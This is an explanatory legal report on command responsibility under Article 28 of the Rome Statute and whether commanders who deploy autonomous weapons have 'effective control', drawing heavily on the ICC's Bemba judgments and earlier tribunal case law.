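# Effective command and control, effective authority and control, and the commander's responsibility for autonomous weapons

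## Commanders, autonomous weapons and the law that connects them

Command responsibility is a rule of international criminal law that lets a court convict a military commander for crimes committed by subordinates. It applies if the commander knew, or should have known, what the subordinates were doing and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution. The best-known version is Article 28 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The rule developed around commanders and soldiers, but armies now also have weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who sends out such a weapon has the kind of control that Article 28 requires.

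*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a case that illustrates the difficulty. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city during fighting. The general knows that the weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants before but, under pressure to get results, dismisses the warnings and lets it operate independently. The weapon misidentifies a school as an enemy compound and strikes it, killing dozens of children and teachers.

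The general chose the weapon and the city but not the school, and may have had soldiers on hand who could have switched the weapon off. Which of these must the general have controlled before a court can convict?

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape or sound. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore knows what kind of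 target the weapon will attack, but not which one, or exactly when or where.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does. The definition excludes drones that only fly themselves, missiles that lock on to a target someone has already picked, and decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people who then decide. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

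People in this field also talk about where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) has the usual definitions:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot use lethal force until a person authorises it.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises.
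- With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no human input after activation.

A weapon with a human in the loop is not autonomous in the sense above, because a person still approves each attack. The labels describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself, since some weapons have an autonomous mode that the crew can turn on or off. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. It has a human in the loop if a marine has to approve each shot, but without that step it is an autonomous weapon.

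According to the ICRC, armed forces already use autonomous weapons, typically against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The German research institute GIGA (2026) reports the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan that cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities.

### Direct responsibility and command responsibility

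A prosecutor can charge a general with taking part in a crime, which lawyers call direct responsibility, or with failing to control the people who carried it out, which they call command responsibility.

Article 25(3) of the Rome Statute covers direct responsibility. It applies to anyone who commits a crime alone, jointly or through another person, who orders, solicits or induces a crime, or who assists with the purpose of making the crime easier to commit. If the general had sent the weapon out to kill the children, the case would be easy. Coco regards the weapon as an instrument and its user as an ordinary perpetrator, much like someone who pulls a trigger.

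The mental element makes it hard to convict a general who meant to hit the enemy. Unless a provision sets a different standard, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A general who has read reports of past mistakes knows only that another might happen, which falls short of awareness that it will.

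Whether knowingly taking a risk is enough to convict depends on which law the court applies. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers attacks on civilians carried out "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary on that treaty and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both extend the word to recklessness, where a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. Coco thinks a court could convict the general as a principal perpetrator under that law. Conviction would be harder at the ICC. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that many scholars take Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, to exclude recklessness, although it is still disputed whether the separate word "intentionally", in the war crime of attacking civilians, covers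 some risk-taking. Carelessness alone is not enough under either treaty.

Charging the general with ordering or assisting a crime doesn't solve the problem. The general ordered a deployment, not an attack on a school. Assisting requires a crime to assist, and Coco points out that there may be none if a fully autonomous system performed the whole act.

Command responsibility rests on what the commander failed to do. A military commander can be guilty without intending the crime or even knowing about it, so long as he or she should have known. Bo and colleagues note that this is why people often present command responsibility as the answer to a feared accountability gap for autonomous weapons.

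Prosecutors used command responsibility as a fallback before autonomous weapons became a concern. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, commanded a militia whose soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. According to the ICC's trial judgment, the prosecution charged him as a co-perpetrator or, in the alternative, as a commander or superior. In June 2009 the pre-trial judges allowed the case to proceed only on command responsibility. In 2016 Bemba became the first person the court convicted under Article 28, and in 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. Most of what the ICC's judges have written about Article 28 comes from this case.

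### The elements of Article 28

Article 28(a) makes a military commander responsible for the crimes of forces under his or her "effective command and control, or effective authority and control". At least on one reading of that clause, the crimes must have occurred "as a result of his or her failure to exercise control properly". The commander must have known of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" open to him or her to prevent or repress them, or to pass the matter to the authorities. Scozia's extracts from the *Trial Judgment in the Case of the Prosecutor V. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* and McDermott's note on the same judgment show how the trial judges divided this test into the following elements, which a prosecutor has to prove.

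1. The accused was a commander with control over forces. Formal appointment is unnecessary, because the article also covers a person "effectively acting as a military commander". Courts look for a material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit them for prosecution.
2. Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. Where soldiers have shot prisoners, this element is about evidence. In the school case it is also a question of law, because the weapon fired and a weapon has no intent.
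3. The commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing such crimes or were about to. The Yugoslavia tribunal looked for information that had put the commander on notice. Under the Rome Statute, as Bo and colleagues explain, the question is whether a commander who was doing the job properly would have found out. The general had the reports of earlier mistakes. Still, knowing that a weapon makes errors is not quite the same as knowing that one's forces are about to commit a crime, and Coco thinks it unclear how far commanders must anticipate malfunctions.
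4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The appeal judges who acquitted Bemba insisted on looking at the measures actually available to the commander at the time. For the general, those might include a smaller search area, closer supervision or leaving the weapon at the base.
5. The failure to exercise control led to the crime. Judges disagree about whether this is an element at all.

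The disagreement over causation comes from the words "as a result of" in Article 28. *Separate Opinion of Steiner* (2016) reads them as requiring a causal link between the commander's failure and the crimes. Amnesty International had argued in 2009 that they mean the commander's criminal responsibility must result from the failure, but the crimes need not. The grammar allows both readings. Judge Steiner's is hard to reconcile with Article 28's express coverage of failures to report, since a commander who merely fails to report a massacre afterwards cannot have caused it. A defender of that reading can answer that the commander's earlier poor control is the failure that must have had an effect.

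The appeal did not settle whether command responsibility includes a causal requirement. Sadat, a law professor writing soon after the acquittal, counted two of the five appeal judges for the requirement and two against, with the fifth judge's opinion not yet published. A separate opinion in the appeal (ICC, 2018) discusses omissions as causes and the purpose of Article 28, and weighs dereliction of duty against complicity in the subordinate's crime. Coco still calls the causal requirement controversial in 2026. In the school case, causation may be one of the easier things to prove if a tighter search area would have kept the weapon away from the building. It is harder to prove if nobody can reconstruct why the weapon misidentified the school as a compound.

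Article 28(b) deals with superiors who are not military commanders, such as civilian officials. It requires "effective authority and control", the same words as the second alternative for commanders, but its other requirements are more favourable to the accused. The "should have known" standard does not apply, so the prosecutor must show that the superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. A defence minister who never asked how a weapon was performing is therefore less exposed to liability than a general who also failed to ask.

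### Where the rule came from

Article 28 grew out of the older principle of responsible command, that an armed force must have an answerable leader. The pre-trial judges in Bemba's case took responsible command to involve some organisation, including the possibility of imposing discipline and the ability to plan and carry out military operations.

Additional Protocol I turned the principle into duties. Article 87 obliges commanders to make sure that their troops know the law of war, to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to punish or report them. Article 86 makes superiors responsible if they had information from which they should have concluded that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach, and they did not do what was feasible to stop it. The Guide to Humanitarian Law then traces command responsibility through the statutes of the Yugoslavia tribunal (1993, Article 7(3))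 and the Rwanda tribunal (1994, Article 6(3)). Judges at both tribunals applied it to people who held power in fact as well as to those who held it by appointment.

The Rome Statute keeps the core of the earlier law on command responsibility, but it separates military commanders from other superiors and gives each group its own standard of knowledge. It also adds the "as a result of" clause, which has no counterpart in Additional Protocol I.

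### Who decides what about a weapon

In a real force, several people make the decisions that put a weapon over a school, and some of them are outside the chain of command. This report has so far treated them as one person, "the commander".

Engineers, often at private companies, build the weapon and may write much of its targeting software. Government lawyers review a new weapon before it enters service, and their advice on lawful use may be included in the troops' manual. A senior commander then decides whether to use the weapon in a campaign, what kinds of target it may attack, and which officers may authorise a launch. A unit commander authorises the particular mission and sets its area, hours and target profile, taking into account who else is likely to be there. An operator activates and watches the weapon and, if the system allows, can cancel or suspend an attack. Armies divide these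 jobs differently, and a commander may change the weapon's settings in the field, so the division between the people who build it and the people who use it is not always clear.

A commander's most demanding legal duties come before the weapon is activated. The ICRC holds that, because nobody will choose the individual target, commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon and on where it operates. By that standard, the general erred before the weapon reached the school.

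Nobody in the chain can check everything, though. Bo and colleagues argue that users may assume that people earlier in the chain acted in good faith, for example when they tested the weapon and wrote the manual. But using a weapon outside the conditions in the manual can count against the user, because it is evidence of what they knew or intended.

Article 28 can apply to any of the commanders in this chain. The trial judges in Bemba's case applied it to superiors at every level, down to leaders with only a few men under them. How much it requires of senior commanders is less clear. Two of the judges who acquitted Bemba wrote that a higher-level commander's main responsibility is to ensure that unit commanders can control their troops. Sadat objected that this reverses much of international criminal law theory. If the two judges are right, a senior commander who approved the weapon for city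 fighting and put a competent officer in charge has a fair defence.

The operator's conduct also affects whether Article 28 applies. If the operator deliberately sent the weapon against civilians, the operator committed a war crime, and Article 28 applies to the officers above as usual. But if the operator followed orders, watched the screen and saw nothing wrong until the strike, no human subordinate has committed a crime. Unless the weapon itself can count among the "forces" under the general's control, the prosecutor must again rely on Article 25 and face the problem of proving intent.

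## What the two phrases in Article 28 mean

Article 28(a) covers military commanders and people "effectively acting" as commanders. It describes their control over their forces as either "effective command and control" or "effective authority and control". The words "as the case may be" follow the second phrase in Public.Law's online copy of the *Rome Statute*. The treaty does not define either phrase. If the second phrase required less control than the first, it might cover a general with only limited control over an autonomous weapon.

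### How "authority" got into the treaty

The word "authority" was in doubt for most of the negotiations. The pre-trial judges who sent Jean-Pierre Bemba's case to trial traced the word's history in the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009). It first appeared in a 1997 draft, in the square brackets negotiators use for wording they have not agreed on. The brackets were still there when the Rome Conference opened in June 1998. According to a footnote in a working paper of 22 June, some delegations thought it "unnecessary and possibly confusing" to add "effective authority and control" to the existing text.

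Delegates also argued about whom the rule should cover. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998), Per Saland of Sweden, introducing this part of the draft on 16 June, said the basic question was whether responsibility should extend only to military commanders or to any superior, including civilians. He said much of the drafting would be easy once delegates had settled it. Two weeks later *On the Record* (1998), a newsletter that followed the conference, reported a compromise. The United States had pushed for a clearer rule, and the new draft covered warlords "who control irregular forces" as well as military commanders. Civilian superiors got a more lenient standard of knowledge, on the grounds that they may have less control over their subordinates.

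This probably explains the second phrase, "effective authority and control". "Authority" describes the power of a warlord or a minister better than "command" does. The delegations that objected to adding the phrase called it superfluous and confusing, which suggests they did not think it lowered the amount of control a prosecutor must prove.

### Paragraphs 412 and 413 of the Bemba decision

In paragraph 412, the pre-trial judges found that the choice between "command" and "authority" has "no substantial effect" on how much control a prosecutor must prove. They pointed out that both phrases contain the words "effective" and "control", and that the objections in Rome suggest some drafters saw no difference in meaning.

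Paragraph 413 deals with the word "or" between the two phrases. The judges wanted to avoid making either phrase redundant. They consulted a dictionary, which defined "command" as "authority, especially over armed forces" and "authority" as the "power or right to give orders and enforce obedience". They decided that the phrases must have "close, but distinct meanings". They said the degree of control is the same under both, but "effective authority" may refer to the "modality, manner or nature" in which a commander exercises it.

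The judges suggested in a footnote that "effective authority and control" may refer to superiors who are not in the "direct" chain of command. For example, a colonel in charge of a sector might start giving orders to a drone crew from another regiment, and the crew might obey. The colonel would then have authority over the crew in practice, even though nobody had placed it under the colonel's command. The older law already allowed for this. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international criminal law, notes that Article 87 of Additional Protocol I covers "other persons under their control" as well as the armed forces under a commander's command. A commander can therefore be responsible for people who are not formally his or her subordinates.

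The dictionary argument is weak, though. If command is a kind of authority, then everyone who has effective command also has effective authority, and the first phrase becomes the redundant one. The judges' case for a distinct meaning depends on the assumption that treaty drafters do not include redundant words, which is doubtful for a phrase that stayed in brackets for more than a year and that some delegates called unnecessary. But their finding on the level of control does not depend on that assumption.

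### Appointed and unappointed commanders

Another reading is that the two phrases refer to different kinds of commander. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, acknowledge that "command" and "authority" are usually taken to refer to the same thing. But they add that one can say "command" relates to de jure commanders, who hold their position by law or appointment, and "authority" to de facto commanders, who lead in practice without that formal status.

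The text gives this reading some support. The words "as the case may be" suggest that each phrase applies to a different kind of person, and the order fits, since the article names the military commander first and the person acting as one second. The pre-trial judges started from the same pairing in paragraph 412. The reading also fits US military usage. The Department of Defense dictionary, as quoted by Buchan and Tsagourias, defines command as authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment".

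Article 28(b), which covers superiors who are not military commanders, poses a difficulty for this reading. It uses only the phrase "effective authority and control", yet the pre-trial judges understood it to cover civilians in both de jure and de facto positions. A defence minister holds office by appointment, so "authority" cannot mean unappointed power everywhere in the article. The word could still have that narrower meaning in Article 28(a), where it contrasts with "command". Even there the colonel is an exception, as an appointed officer with authority over a crew that he or she does not formally command. The distinction between de jure and de facto works as a rule of thumb, which is all that Buchan and Tsagourias claim for it.

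Whichever reading is right, appointment does not prove control. In the Bemba case, the International Criminal Court's trial judges held that formal appointment is neither required nor sufficient, though it can be evidence of control (*Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute*, 2016). In the Prlić case, included in the Case Matrix Network's digest of case law, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a leader without formal appointment must have de facto control commensurate with the control required of a de jure superior. They also wanted proof that people actually followed the superior's orders.

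### The second phrase in Bemba's trial

The phrase used in the charges against Bemba defined the case he had to answer. The pre-trial judges confirmed the charges solely on the basis of his "effective authority and control" over the militia's troops. The trial judges therefore asked only whether he had exercised that kind of control as a person effectively acting as a military commander. They did not consider whether he also had "effective command and control", which would have required the same degree of control.

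The trial judges followed the 2009 decision on the meaning of the words and repeated its dictionary definitions. The earlier judges had written that "authority" may refer to the manner of control, while the trial judges wrote more firmly that both "command" and "authority" denote it. They said the required level of control is the same whichever phrase applies and whether or not the accused is an appointed commander. They did not explain what the different manners of control are.

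But the trial judges drew the line between the two kinds of commander differently. The 2009 decision had put the leaders of rebel groups and militias among the "military-like" commanders, who act as commanders without legal appointment. The trial judges held that the term "military commander" also covers people whom an irregular force appoints under its own rules, written or unwritten, so a militia that chooses its leader by custom can have a de jure commander. Both sets of judges cited the same footnote from the June 1998 working paper. Bemba, who had an official position in his movement, might have qualified as a de jure commander, but the trial judges kept to the prosecution's description of him as a person effectively acting as a commander.

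For a leader without an appointment, largely the same evidence shows whether the person acts as a commander and whether he or she has effective authority and control. The trial judges called the two questions "intrinsically linked". Evidence that fighters obey the person's orders and accept his or her discipline helps to establish both.

The line between Article 28(a) and Article 28(b) matters more to the accused than the difference between the two phrases. Both provisions contain the words "effective authority and control", so a court cannot use those words to decide which one covers a political leader with an armed wing. It has to decide whether the leader was effectively acting as a military commander. If so, the stricter "should have known" standard in Article 28(a) applies.

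The pre-trial judges analyzed only Article 28(a) and did not decide whether the shared words require civilian superiors to have the same control as military commanders. The words probably do require this. In the Čelebići case, which is also in the Case Matrix Network's digest, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal extended the doctrine to civilian superiors only so far as their control was similar to that of military commanders. The concern that civilians have less control, which the newsletter reported from Rome, led to a different standard of knowledge rather than a different standard of control.

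### Command and control in military doctrine

"Command and control" is also a military term, often shortened to C2. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the US definition, under which "a properly designated commander" exercises authority and direction over the forces assigned or attached for a mission. The commander uses a system of people, equipment, facilities and procedures to plan, direct, monitor and correct an operation. Diplomats often use the phrase in this sense. At United Nations talks, for example, Greece asked for autonomous weapons to stay under an appropriate "human chain of command and control".

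Cherry and Johnson, two US officers who teach law at the Naval War College, argue that autonomous systems are subject to command and control just as military units are. They compare a platoon of marines with a self-driving car. The platoon's commander sets the mission and its goals, and the marines decide how to carry it out within their orders, the rules of engagement and the law of war. The car also has some freedom in how it completes its journey, but its program can contain geographic limits and safety mechanisms that return control to a person. Cherry and Johnson conclude that existing law, together with responsible state policy and practice, provides enough command and control for lawful use of autonomous weapons.

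Article 28 has a different test from that account, which may be right about how a well-run army manages its weapons. The US definition of command and control requires a properly designated commander and is concerned with accomplishing the mission. A court applying Article 28 looks for a material ability to deal with crimes, so a militia leader whom nobody designated can pass the legal test without having command and control in the US military sense.

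Conversely, an army can have a designated commander, trained operators, approved targets and good communications with headquarters, and still be unable to stop a particular weapon after launch. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Its designers had planned the attack in detail, down to the models of industrial controller the worm would look for. But the facility's network was not connected to the internet, so the operators could not communicate with the worm once it was inside. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander's effective control is open to question in such a case and that a prosecutor would have to prove it on the facts.

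Yet they also write that the law requires "a functional command and control system". As a complete test this is too lenient, because the Stuxnet operation could have had a fully functional system until the weapon was released. The test also doesn't show whether the weapon is a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias think a weapon can be a subordinate because it operates within such a system, but that is a further claim, which the military definition does not establish.

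### Three people who control drones

Suppose an army appoints a captain to lead a unit of four operators with a dozen autonomous drones. The captain is a military commander, so the natural phrase is "effective command and control". If an operator deliberately sets a drone to attack civilians, the captain has a human subordinate who committed a crime. The captain's appointment is evidence of control over that operator, but it may not be enough if the operators routinely ignore the captain's orders. If all four operators follow the rules and a drone kills civilians anyway, the prosecutor has to argue that the drone itself belongs to the captain's "forces".

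A militia leader with no rank has received similar drones from a foreign state, and some of the thirty fighters who obey the leader launch them. The leader is a person effectively acting as a military commander, unless the militia's own customs amount to an appointment, and has effective authority and control over the fighters. The leader can be responsible for their crimes on the same terms as the captain. The foreign state's role as supplier does not change the leader's control over the fighters, although the state may also have some control if it can update or disable the drones.

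The militia case becomes much harder if the leader has no fighters and launches the drones alone. In 2009 the pre-trial judges described a de facto commander as someone who exercises effective control over "a group of persons through a chain of command". The leader has no such group, so if drones are not forces, the leader is not a commander but a person using weapons, and the relevant provision is Article 25. The captain, by contrast, would still be a commander by appointment even if all the operators went home and left the drones running.

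The third person is a staff officer who watches an autonomous weapon from an operations room. The officer can stop the weapon by pressing a button, but commands nobody. The officer sees the weapon turn towards a school and does nothing. In everyday language the officer had control, and certainly could have prevented the strike, but was neither an appointed commander nor someone acting as one.

Case law from the earlier tribunals weighs against treating the button as effective control. The appeal chamber of the Rwanda tribunal held in its 2014 Bizimungu judgment, which concerned attacks by the Interahamwe militia, that an ability to prevent or punish crimes amounts to effective control only if a superior-subordinate relationship already exists. The appeal judges in the Čelebići case, also in the Case Matrix Network's digest, required the accused to be senior to the perpetrator in some formal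 or informal hierarchy. They recognised that one of two soldiers of equal rank might have purely practical power over the other, but that power does not make the soldier senior. Buchan and Tsagourias likewise write that ad hoc command and control in a particular instance does not meet the legal requirement.

The result could depend on how the button works. If it sends a message to the weapon's crew, and the crew regularly treats such messages as orders, the officer may have informal seniority over the crew, similar to the colonel's authority over another regiment's drones. If the button acts directly on the weapon, nobody obeys the officer. Even a court that accepted the weapon as a subordinate would need a reason to treat the officer, rather than the commander who sent it out, as its superior. Article 28 may therefore not cover the person best placed to prevent the strike.

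The two phrases help a court decide who can be a commander. They cover the captain, the leader of the thirty fighters and probably the colonel, but not the staff officer whom nobody obeys. The only thing they establish about the amount of control is that "authority" is not an easier test than "command". A court cannot work out from either word how quickly a commander must be able to stop a weapon, or how closely he or she must watch it.

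The two phrases also don't settle whether "forces" can include machines. The pre-trial judges wrote "forces (subordinates)" when they listed the elements of Article 28(a), and Article 28(b) itself uses "subordinates". Both suggest people, but the judges were dealing with a militia's soldiers and had no reason to consider anything else. They also held, when discussing causation, that they had to interpret Article 28(a) strictly. A defence lawyer would quote that passage against a prosecutor who argued that a general's forces included a drone.

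## How courts decide whether a commander had effective control

Article 28(a) does not specify how much control counts as "effective". The judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) took their standard from the Yugoslavia tribunal, mainly from its Čelebići case, which concerned crimes against detainees in a prison camp in Bosnia. In 2001 the tribunal's appeal judges defined effective control as a "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". The superior must have this ability in practice. In the passages that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the judges accepted that the ability could come from law or from the facts, and that the superior could exercise it in any way.

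In 2016 the International Criminal Court's trial judges applied this test to Jean-Pierre Bemba. They adjusted it to the wording of Article 28, under which the ability to refer crimes for prosecution also counts. On appeal, Bemba's lawyers disputed whether he met the test and what evidence could prove that he did, but they did not challenge the test itself.

### Preventing, punishing and reporting

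The test requires the power to prevent or punish crimes, so the power to punish can be enough on its own. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal charged Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, with failing to punish those responsible for rocket attacks on Zagreb, but not with failing to prevent the attacks. He argued that by leaving out the second charge, they had conceded that he had no control over the perpetrators. The appeal judges rejected this argument in 2013. They said that the duties to prevent and to punish involve different conduct at different times, and that the ability to prevent a crime is "not necessarily a prerequisite" for effective control.

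A colonel who is asleep when a patrol shoots its prisoners can't stop the shooting, but may be able to have the patrol arrested in the morning. Under the Perišić judges' view, that ability could be enough to establish effective control, though the ICC's pre-trial judges added that the commander must have control at least when the crimes are about to happen.

The third alternative, submitting the matter to the authorities, could make the test far too easy to meet, since even an army cook can report a massacre to a prosecutor. Still, the trial judges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's Blaškić case said that a commander's material ability might consist of submitting reports to the competent authorities. Bemba's trial judges likewise said that a commander without disciplinary powers could propose a sanction to a superior who has them, or send the case to the judicial authorities with whatever evidence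 he could find. The cook does not meet the test because courts also require the perpetrators to be the accused's subordinates.

### Influence, equal rank and fighters nobody controls

Prosecutors in the Čelebići case argued that substantial influence over the perpetrators should be enough. The appeal judges found too little support for this in state practice or earlier judgments. Trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal had earlier written in the Kayishema case that influence could suffice if the accused had used it to order the crime, or had failed to prevent the crime despite having that influence. The ICC followed Čelebići, and its trial judges in the Bemba case held that even substantial influence falls short of effective control.

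The trial judgment in Perišić's case shows that a person can have considerable influence over officers without having effective control. Some officers served in the Bosnian Serb army while the Yugoslav army employed them. Perišić could end their contracts, suspend their salaries and verify promotions that brought them benefits. But he could not give them binding orders, and he had only a secondary role in disciplining them for what they did in Bosnia. The judges concluded that he did not have effective control over them.

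Someone may also be able to stop a crime without being the perpetrator's superior. The judges in the Čelebići case gave the example of a soldier who can restrain another of equal rank. They declined to extend command responsibility to such a soldier because the doctrine had developed for people whose position gives them authority over others. In the Halilović case, the tribunal's appeal judges accepted that a person may have the material ability to prevent and punish crimes without being the perpetrator's superior.

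The Bizimungu case requires that a superior-subordinate relationship already exist, but proving this may take little extra evidence. The trial judges in that case did not expressly find that the Interahamwe militiamen were subordinates of Augustin Bizimungu, the army's chief of staff. The appeal judges treated that finding as implicit because the trial judges had relied on the same factors to find effective control. In an army or militia, evidence of control will usually prove subordination too. The requirement matters more where a person could have intervened but had no authority over the perpetrator, such as a soldier of equal rank.

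In the Kunarac case, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander can have effective control over people who serve under him temporarily or ad hoc, but he must have that control when they commit the crimes.

The Hadžihasanović case concerned the El Mujahedin detachment, a unit made up largely of foreign volunteers that fought alongside the Bosnian army. Enver Hadžihasanović, who commanded one of that army's corps, had benefited from the detachment's fighting, and no rival authority controlled it. The tribunal's appeal judges held that these facts did not prove that he controlled it. A commander can benefit from fighters he does not control, and if no one else controls them, it may be that nobody does. Bemba's trial judges cited the trial judgment in the same case for the related point that the "mere participation" of several units in a joint operation does not show that one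 commander controlled them all.

### The ten factors

Courts usually have to infer control from what a commander did and what the troops did in response. In paragraph 188 of their judgment, Bemba's trial judges listed ten factors that may indicate effective control. The 2009 decision that sent his case to trial had listed eight. The trial judges merged some of these and added four more: access to the means of war, control of finances, dealings with outsiders, and ideology and public profile. They cited the Special Court for Sierra Leone's judgment on leaders of the Armed Forces Revolutionary Council (AFRC), a group that had fought alongside rebels, for three of the four. The longer list is therefore better suited to forces without a regular army's ranks and paperwork.

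The table groups the factors by what they show and gives the trial judges' findings about Bemba.

| What the factors show | Factors | Findings about Bemba |
|---|---|---|
| Power to order | (1) Official position and actual tasks; (2) power to issue orders, including orders to fight; (3) capacity to reassign units or change the command structure | President of his movement and commander-in-chief of its army; he could and did issue operational orders |
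| Obedience | (4) Capacity to ensure compliance, including whether the forces actually followed orders | A colonel in the field relayed and carried out his orders |
| Discipline | (5) Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members and to start investigations | He set up inquiries and a court-martial, and used his disciplinary powers at least four times |
| Deployment | (6) Authority to send forces into hostilities and withdraw them at any moment | He chose the units and their commanders, sent them in and later withdrew them |
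| Means of war | (7) Independent access to, and control over, weapons and communications; (8) control over finances | He controlled the movement's funding, and its headquarters kept supplying the troops |
| Public role | (9) Capacity to represent the forces to outsiders; (10) representing the movement's ideology, with a public profile | He dealt with the United Nations representative and answered reports of crimes |

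The judges described the factors as "more a matter of evidence than of substantive law", a phrase from the earlier tribunals. A prosecutor does not have to prove all ten, and a commander who meets most of them could still lack control. The judges did not say how much weight each factor carries, but obedience seems to matter most, because a commander cannot prevent or punish crimes through orders that everyone ignores.

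Documents can mislead a court about who had the power to give orders. In the Kordić and Čerkez case, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal warned that a signature on an order to release a detainee may be a formality or may merely carry out someone else's decision. They wanted to know what the document contained and whether anyone had acted on it. They also cited the Ministries case, a trial of German officials after the Second World War, in which an official's name on a distribution list could show that someone meant him to have the information, but not that he had any power to decide.

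A commander's public role is weaker evidence on its own. A politician can negotiate for an armed group and represent its cause in public without being able to discipline its fighters. Control over money is also ambiguous, as Perišić's power over salaries showed. These factors are more useful in combination with the others. Someone who pays the fighters, chooses their officers and can recall them from the front is less likely to have only influence.

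Paragraph 190 lists three signs that a commander may lack effective control:

- Another authority has exclusive control over the forces.
- The forces disregard or fail to comply with the accused's orders or instructions.
- The chain of command is weak or malfunctioning.

The word "exclusive" in the first sign matters because two commanders can both have effective control over the same soldiers. Proof that somebody else could give them orders therefore does not clear the accused. Nor does the absence of a rival authority prove that the accused had control, since, as the Hadžihasanović case shows, a commander may lack control even when no rival authority exists.

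### Bemba's control from another country

During the fighting, Bemba stayed mostly at his headquarters in Gbadolite, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About 1,500 of his soldiers were in the neighbouring Central African Republic, helping President Ange-Félix Patassé put down a rebellion. Bemba's lawyers argued that these troops had come under the command of the Central African authorities.

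The trial judges first found that Bemba had effective control over his movement's forces in general, and then asked whether that control extended to the contingent abroad. The second step was necessary because a leader with complete power over an army at home can lose it over soldiers lent to an ally.

The soldiers of Bemba's movement had cooperated with the Central African authorities throughout, which the judges considered natural for a foreign force that knew neither the terrain nor the enemy. But the contingent had mainly operated independently of other forces, and the movement had kept command of it. The judges also distinguished effective control from "unity of command", the military principle that only one person should command a unit at a time. That principle helps an army function, but a court can still find that several superiors had the power to deal with the same soldiers' crimes.

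Colonel Moustapha, the senior commander in the field, reported directly and regularly to Bemba, and commanders communicated with headquarters by radio and satellite phone. Bemba sometimes bypassed his own general staff to give commanders instructions. The judges found that he had issued operational orders, but did not treat this as decisive. They gave particular weight to his having kept the main disciplinary authority over the contingent, including powers of arrest. They saw no sign that he had ever lost that authority, regardless of how much he used it. That reasoning must be right, since command responsibility punishes people for failing to use their powers.

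The troops' withdrawal was further evidence that Bemba had effective control. He had discussed it with the United Nations representative in November 2002, and when he finally ordered it in March 2003, the troops left.

### The acquittal

On 8 June 2018 the Appeals Chamber reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The majority gave two reasons in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018). First, many of the criminal acts in the conviction were outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. Second, for those remaining acts, the trial judges had made serious errors in finding that Bemba failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures". The ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains that the majority addressed only these issues because they were enough to decide the appeal. The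 majority did not overturn the finding of effective control as such.

In deciding which measures a commander must take, the majority began with the commander's material ability, because nobody can be blamed for failing to do what they had no power to do. Commanders do not have to take every conceivable measure. They may weigh benefits and drawbacks, including the effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that they can reasonably expect to work. A court must also identify the specific steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in the same circumstances. The trial judges' list of things Bemba "could have" done did not meet that standard. The list included moving troops away from civilians, but the prosecution had never told Bemba that he should have taken this measure.

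The majority identified seven errors and emphasised two. First, the trial judges had held it against Bemba that he wanted to protect his movement's image, but in the majority's view that desire does not by itself make an inquiry or a trial less adequate. Second, the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. A witness had testified that one of his inquiries included Central Africans because they knew the language and the addresses and could talk to local people more easily.

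The majority also ruled that defects in an independent inquiry do not by themselves count against the commander who set it up. A court must establish that the defects were serious and correctable, and that the commander knew of them and had the authority to correct them.

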